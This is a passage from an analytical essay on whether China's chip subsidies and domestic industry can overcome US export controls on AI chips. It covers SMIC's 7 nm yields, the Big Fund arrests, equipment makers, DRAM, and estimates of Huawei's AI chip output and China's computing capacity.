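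Western chipmakers try not to open a fab until there is enough demand for its chips. According to Miller, managers of Chinese chipmakers are rewarded for building fabs whether or not the fabs make money. One of SMIC's chief executives publicly predicted excess capacity, then promptly raised the company's investment budget by 18%. A third of the fab capacity under construction worldwide was in China. If those fabs push prices down, Western companies earn less and cancel their own projects, so China can gain market share even while its fabs lose money.

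This is compatible with Khan and Flynn's argument, because China could still freely buy the machines for legacy chips. Miller disagreed with them about whether to ban those sales. He said that a sudden ban could leave American manufacturers short of chips, and that a gradual one would give China time to replace the foreign machines, which is easier for legacy chips than for advanced ones. He defined legacy chips as 22 nm and older, so Khan and Flynn's proposed ban at 45 nm would have covered some of them.

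Miller worried that China could threaten to cut off American manufacturers that came to depend on it for legacy chips, which cars, medical devices and military equipment need in large numbers. He also thought China would have less to lose economically from a war over Taiwan if it could make its own legacy chips. These dangers are serious, but a country can dominate the market for legacy chips and still be unable to make good AI chips. Miller's testimony is therefore evidence that Chinese subsidies can succeed, but not that they can defeat the controls on AI.

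### Schneider and ChinaTalk on where the money goes

In August 2022, Schneider, then a senior analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, commented on the arrests in a Bloomberg story republished by TechCentral. He said that if a government puts tens of billions of dollars into an industry, "you're going to have illicit dealings going on", even if it is only building trains and airports. If he is right, corruption alone can't explain why the chip industry fell short, because China has built plenty of trains and airports.

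ChinaTalk has since published other writers' more detailed work on the subsidies. Arrian Ebrahimi, a law student at Georgetown, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows how much China spends on chips in total. China doesn't publish its spending the way the United States does, and many of the companies are private. The OECD study that supplied Khan and Flynn's figures for SMIC covered only 21 listed firms worldwide. Ebrahimi tried to count only the support for equipment companies, using shareholder records and financial reports, and estimated what was missing.

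| Support for Chinese equipment companies, in billions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought by the Big Fund and state-owned companies | 3.26 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Grants and tax credits | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Shares bought by private investors | 3.01 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

State-owned companies bought $2.61 billion of the shares in 2021, four times as much as the Big Fund, so the Big Fund's small investments in equipment greatly understate total state spending. The state spent less in 2023, the first full year of the October 7 controls, than in 2021. This fits Allen's view that China was already trying very hard before the controls, although share sales vary a lot from year to year and COVID lockdowns had strained local governments' budgets. The totals are also rough because Ebrahimi could not find enough data on share purchases in Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment,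 China's main lithography company.

Ebrahimi also checked whether state-owned companies followed the Big Fund's lead, and found no consistent pattern. At AMEC, a leading maker of etching machines, the state-owned shareholders all bought or all sold after only four of 11 changes in the Big Fund's stake. That is a small sample, and selling some shares in a successful company doesn't necessarily mean a lack of support. But if China has to replace many machines at once, it matters whether anyone is making sure each one gets funded, and he found no sign of that.

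Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (2026), looked at guidance funds again for ChinaTalk. By the end of 2024 they had 7.7 trillion yuan of committed capital, including some for infrastructure. CSET had listed as a possible advantage that these funds could, in theory, wait many years for a technology to pay off. Wang found that time horizons get shorter as the money moves down from the national level. National funds may plan for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results before they leave. Over 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals also let investors demand their money back if a company misses a target, such as listing its shares by a set date. Such terms would particularly hurt a company trying to build a lithography machine.

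Wang nevertheless called the system "remarkably effective" at turning a technology into an industry. About 500 electric car ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors could make cars cheaply enough to compete abroad. She saw the recent closure of some 80,000 Chinese AI companies in a similar way, whereas Allen had treated chip company closures as a sign of failure. But Wang's examples come from industries that succeeded, and unlike chipmakers, none of them had to work without foreign machines.

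### Why did the arrests happen in 2022?

The simplest explanation for the arrests is that the executives were corrupt, and the court that convicted Zhao in 2025 found that he was. But Alex Payette, who follows Chinese elite politics at the consultancy Cercius Group, told The Wire China that if corruption were the whole reason, the authorities would be making such arrests "everywhere, all the time". If corruption does fully explain the arrests, they are weak evidence of whether later subsidies will succeed, because theft did not ruin Unigroup.

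The party may also have been punishing poor results. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said senior officials were angry that tens of billions of dollars had not produced the breakthroughs they wanted. In July 2022, while reviewing plans for tougher American sanctions, officials realised that the industry might have overstated its progress. Schneider thought the Big Fund's executives might be "the fall guys", in The Diplomat's paraphrase. He also found the investigations unusually aggressive. Beijing used to cut off funding to troubled programmes, he said, but chips were too important for that.

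If this explanation is right, the subsidies would continue under new people. Leaders would know more about what had gone wrong, which should help. But the new executives would also have learned that failure can end in prison, which might make them hide problems or avoid the many risky investments needed to replace foreign equipment.

Payette suspected factional politics. Zhao was reportedly friendly with the son of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, and the arrests came a few months before a party congress, when purges are common. But another consultant told The Wire China that Zhao owed his career to Chen Xi, a close confidant of Xi Jinping, so it is hard to assign him to one side. An industry insider described the fight over Unigroup as one between a man who wanted to be a "princeling" (a member of a powerful party family) and a real one. If connections decided who won, the new owners might be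 no better at making chips. The arrests would then support Allen's premise that connected people capture the money, but they would not show how well it was spent.

The most hopeful explanation is that Beijing was cleaning up the industry so that it could spend better. The same insider said the arrested executives "may have been what China needed in 2014" but were no longer suitable. The Diplomat expected more cautious, better regulated spending, concentrated on large companies such as SMIC, and perhaps more direct state ownership. More state ownership would be a step backwards by CSET's standards, since Luong and colleagues thought guidance funds were better.

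These explanations can all be partly true. Disappointment probably explains the timing best, because the first detentions came in November 2021, as Unigroup was failing, and most of the others followed the July review. Corruption gave the authorities legal grounds for the detentions. If this reading is right, China's leaders had lost confidence in the people running the programme but not in the programme itself, and the Big Fund's third phase in 2024 is consistent with that.

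## Have Chinese chipmakers since proved the sceptics wrong?

In August 2023, ten months after the October 7 controls, Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Allen had expected the controls to cripple SMIC's 14 nm production line and the most advanced lines at the memory maker YMTC. Instead, SMIC was now making millions of chips that were better than those it had made before the controls.

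### How SMIC made the chip

Allen's CSIS paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published that October, explained what had happened. SMIC had been selling 7 nm chips since at least July 2022, though only simple ones for mining cryptocurrency, and had been working on the improved process since early 2020. It already owned nearly all the machines it needed, because a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its 14 nm equipment at 7 nm. Earlier American rules had denied SMIC only the items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, which covered very few machines. In the six months from November 2020, the Commerce Department approved nearly $42 billion of sales to SMIC. Japan's equipment controls took effect only in July 2023, and the Dutch ones in September.

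The bigger surprise was that SMIC's machines kept working. Washington had assumed that the company would have to shut down or cut back without American spare parts and repairs, and Allen told The Wire China that the phone "really challenged" this assumption. South Korean companies were supplying parts and training staff. Some of Allen's industry sources also said that SMIC bought American parts through shell companies, though others denied that anyone was diverting complete machines. Allen now doubted that even a total American ban would close SMIC's best fabs. He thought closing them would take sudden restrictions on the whole of China by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together.

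So Allen's prediction about SMIC was wrong. The phone also counts against Khan and Flynn, who had made a similar assumption about repairs. But it doesn't refute Allen's argument that China has to replace every machine, because SMIC had succeeded with foreign ones. Industry experts told Allen that Chinese toolmakers could not make even 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs.

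The prediction about YMTC held up better, for a while. Washington blacklisted the company in December 2022, and it had to abandon its plans for a more advanced memory chip. Within a year, newspapers reported that YMTC was preparing to restart advanced production with government subsidies, improved Chinese machines, Dutch and Japanese machines, and American machines it already owned. By May 2025, *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (Ho, 2025) placed YMTC at the global frontier in flash memory.

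### SMIC since 2023

A fab's yield is the share of its chips that work. Allen's sources put SMIC's yield on its new 7 nm process at about 50% in 2023, whereas TSMC had reached 76% in its own early 7 nm production in 2017. AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger than phone chips, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. In March 2025 Allen reported in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that SMIC's yield on Huawei's Ascend AI chips was only about 20%, or about 16 working chips from a wafer with room for about 80. When Nvidia moved to 7 nm in 2020, TSMC's yield on its chips was about 41.5%. The Financial Times had reported that SMIC's yield had risen to 40%, but Allen's sources said this was wrong and may have included chips that worked badly.

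SMIC's yields have probably improved since, but it has barely moved beyond 7 nm. It uses its newest process to make the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported on a teardown that still classed the process as 7 nm. The process packs transistors more densely than before, but the chip is much less efficient than its foreign rivals. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have moved on to 2 nm.

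SMIC's business is doing very well, however. In the second quarter of 2026, its fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity and its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). The following quarter set another record, with 90.8% of sales coming from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive credited AI-related demand, but his examples were chips for power management, memory and controllers. The profits are good evidence that SMIC has found customers for its new fabs, but much weaker evidence of how many AI processors it can make.

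In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than the quality of Chinese designs. Export controls have given Chinese designers plenty of customers, as critics of the controls predicted, but most of these designers now depend on SMIC to make their chips.

### Machines and memory

The executives Allen interviewed in 2023 doubted that Chinese toolmakers could win even 5% of the market for 28 nm equipment within three years. Those three years have passed, but the usual market figures don't separate 28 nm from other nodes, so it is hard to say whether the executives were right. Allen cited an estimate by Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. The tools they sold were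 overwhelmingly for making legacy chips, and mostly for the less critical steps.

CSET found that Chinese toolmakers had 7% to 9% of the world market for etching and deposition machines in 2024. Their share of the Chinese market must be higher, because they sell mainly at home. It would be surprising if their share at 28 nm were still below 5%. The executives were probably right about lithography, though.

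China has also advanced in DRAM, the working memory that computers use while running programs. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT, the country's leading DRAM producer, began mass production on its fifth-generation platform in September 2026. AI chips need stacks of very fast DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. The United States banned foreign companies from selling this memory to China in December 2024, but news of the ban leaked four months early, and Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung. The chips CXMT announced in September are a low-power type used mainly in phones and laptops, so they don't show that CXMT can replace imported high-bandwidth memory.

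### What did the money buy?

*The Power of Innovation*, a CSIS report by Kennedy (2026), puts China's government support for chips at $142 billion between 2014 and 2023, a figure from a chart by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. According to Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*, the figures in the same chart are $39 billion for the United States and $55 billion for South Korea. China's total is very large for a subsidy, but it averages only about $14 billion a year. Allen told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that five American companies alone were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026.

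Kennedy calls the result a "disruptive failure". He classifies industries by how well China has done in them and how much it has disrupted the world market, and he thinks it has disrupted the chip market a lot without catching up. Chinese companies account for 4.5% of the world's chip sales, and American companies for more than half. The Chinese companies spend 9.2% of their revenue on research and development, about half the American rate.

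Beijing has nevertheless continued to spend. The third phase of the Big Fund, registered in May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), is slightly larger than the first two combined. It is supposed to concentrate on chokepoints the earlier phases neglected, such as chipmaking equipment and design software. Registered capital is only what shareholders have promised to pay in, so the fund may have much less to invest. Guidance funds have often fallen short of their targets.

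Ho sees the waste very differently. Local officials' careers depend on how well their economies do, so cities and provinces each support their own firms at every stage of the supply chain. Weaker firms keep expanding and drive prices down, but low prices also force firms to cut costs and improve. The best gain market share, and the central government eventually adopts them as national champions. Ho's examples include CXMT, backed by the city of Hefei, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Shenzhen.

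If Ho is right, officials don't have to be good at choosing firms, because domestic competition plays the role that export discipline played in South Korea. Wuhan, for example, lost a fortune on HSMC but is also home to YMTC. Ho names the successes without adding up what the failures cost, so his argument doesn't establish that China got good value. But it does explain why a long list of failures is weak evidence that the whole programme will fail.

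The argument is much less convincing for AI chips. Competition can only produce winners if there are several firms, and SMIC is China's only foundry at 7 nm. Designers who are unhappy with its yields or prices can't switch to a Chinese rival.

### Do the controls make China invest more?

Many critics think the controls have backfired. The Cipher Brief, for example, wrote that they have "supercharged" China's drive for self-sufficiency. In late 2023 Allen partly agreed. He told The Wire China that it would make sense to sell China either nearly everything or almost nothing, but not to keep threatening China while still selling it the machines, as he thought American policy had largely done.

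He gave a fuller answer in his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025). China evidently doesn't need export controls to make it invest in an industry. The United States put none on the machines that make solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. The United States also let Tesla build cars in Shanghai, where Tesla trained Chinese suppliers and workers who now help its competitors. Allen argued that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depends mostly on how difficult the technology is. He cited a 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which expected China to beat its official 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials.

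The comparison shows that China might have spent heavily on chips anyway, but not that the controls had no effect on how much it spent. Allen's own example of YMTC suggests they did have an effect. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology, although no significant controls applied to the company yet. Allen says YMTC acted out of fear of future controls, and what Washington had just done to ZTE and Huawei gave it reason to fear them.

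It is also hard to separate the effect of export controls from the difficulty of the technology, because Washington mostly restricts technology that few countries can make. Either could explain China's slow progress in lithography. But if controls always sped up Chinese progress, lithography should be one of China's successes, since China has been unable to buy the most advanced lithography machines for longer than almost any other equipment. SMIC reportedly ordered one in April 2018, and China still can't make its own.

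Allen concluded that the controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese firms, which fits CSET's findings about toolmakers. A control's effect therefore depends on whether Chinese firms are close enough to making a replacement to benefit from the extra demand the control creates.

Allen's view of Chinese subsidies has changed more than his view of the controls. In his 2023 report on China's strategy, he thought relying on the home market instead of exports was possible but risky. Late that year he still described China's record on corruption as "hugely problematic", and he doubted that jailing people would fix it. In December 2025 he told senators that the home market was big enough for Chinese firms to reach a competitive scale. By then, his case for the controls relied mainly on how hard chipmaking machines are to make.

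### How much computing power does China have?

In March 2025 Allen expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. He reported that SMIC had obtained American machines that other Chinese companies had bought to make less advanced chips, and that it aimed to process 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year. With a yield of 20%, that would give 800,000 working dies (pieces of silicon) a month. Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, and about a quarter of the chips failed during assembly. If SMIC used all of that capacity for these dies, Huawei could have about 3.6 million 910Cs a year.

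The research group Epoch AI expects far fewer chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip of the year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. In total, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and to remain about four years behind until 2030.

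Even Huawei's past sales overstate how many AI chips SMIC can make. According to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Each 910C has two dies and each 910B has one, so those chips contain about 2.4 million dies. But government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through shell companies in violation of the controls. If that is true, most of the AI chips Huawei had sold by then could have contained dies made by TSMC.

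Cottier and Bye also examined Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used that figure and Huawei's sales to estimate how many chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

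DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is nevertheless turning to Huawei. It reportedly plans to install 160,000 of the new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If these chips perform as Epoch estimates for the 950, the site will be about as powerful as Horinger. Huawei's chips have been better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly found the 910C unattractive for training, though the chip achieved about 60% of an H100's performance when running finished models.

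China also rents computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Epoch's figures, Huawei's entire 2026 chip output will equal only about 750,000 H100s. Chinese AI companies may therefore be getting more computing power from foreign data centres than from a year of Huawei's production.

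Allen thought in 2025 that the United States would have been lucky to keep an AI lead of more than a year or two even with very strict export controls, but that without export controls China might already be ahead. Chinese executives have called the chip shortage a serious problem. In 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, said limited computing power was the most severe problem for the wide adoption of AI in China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

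Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic, telling Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's supply of advanced chips. But Ren's company sells chips, so he has more reason to sound optimistic than Liang, who has to buy them. Liang's remark was about an AI company's budget, not subsidies for fabs, so it doesn't rule out that more state money could eventually produce the chips he wants. It does show that one of China's best AI companies had money for advanced chips but could not freely buy them.
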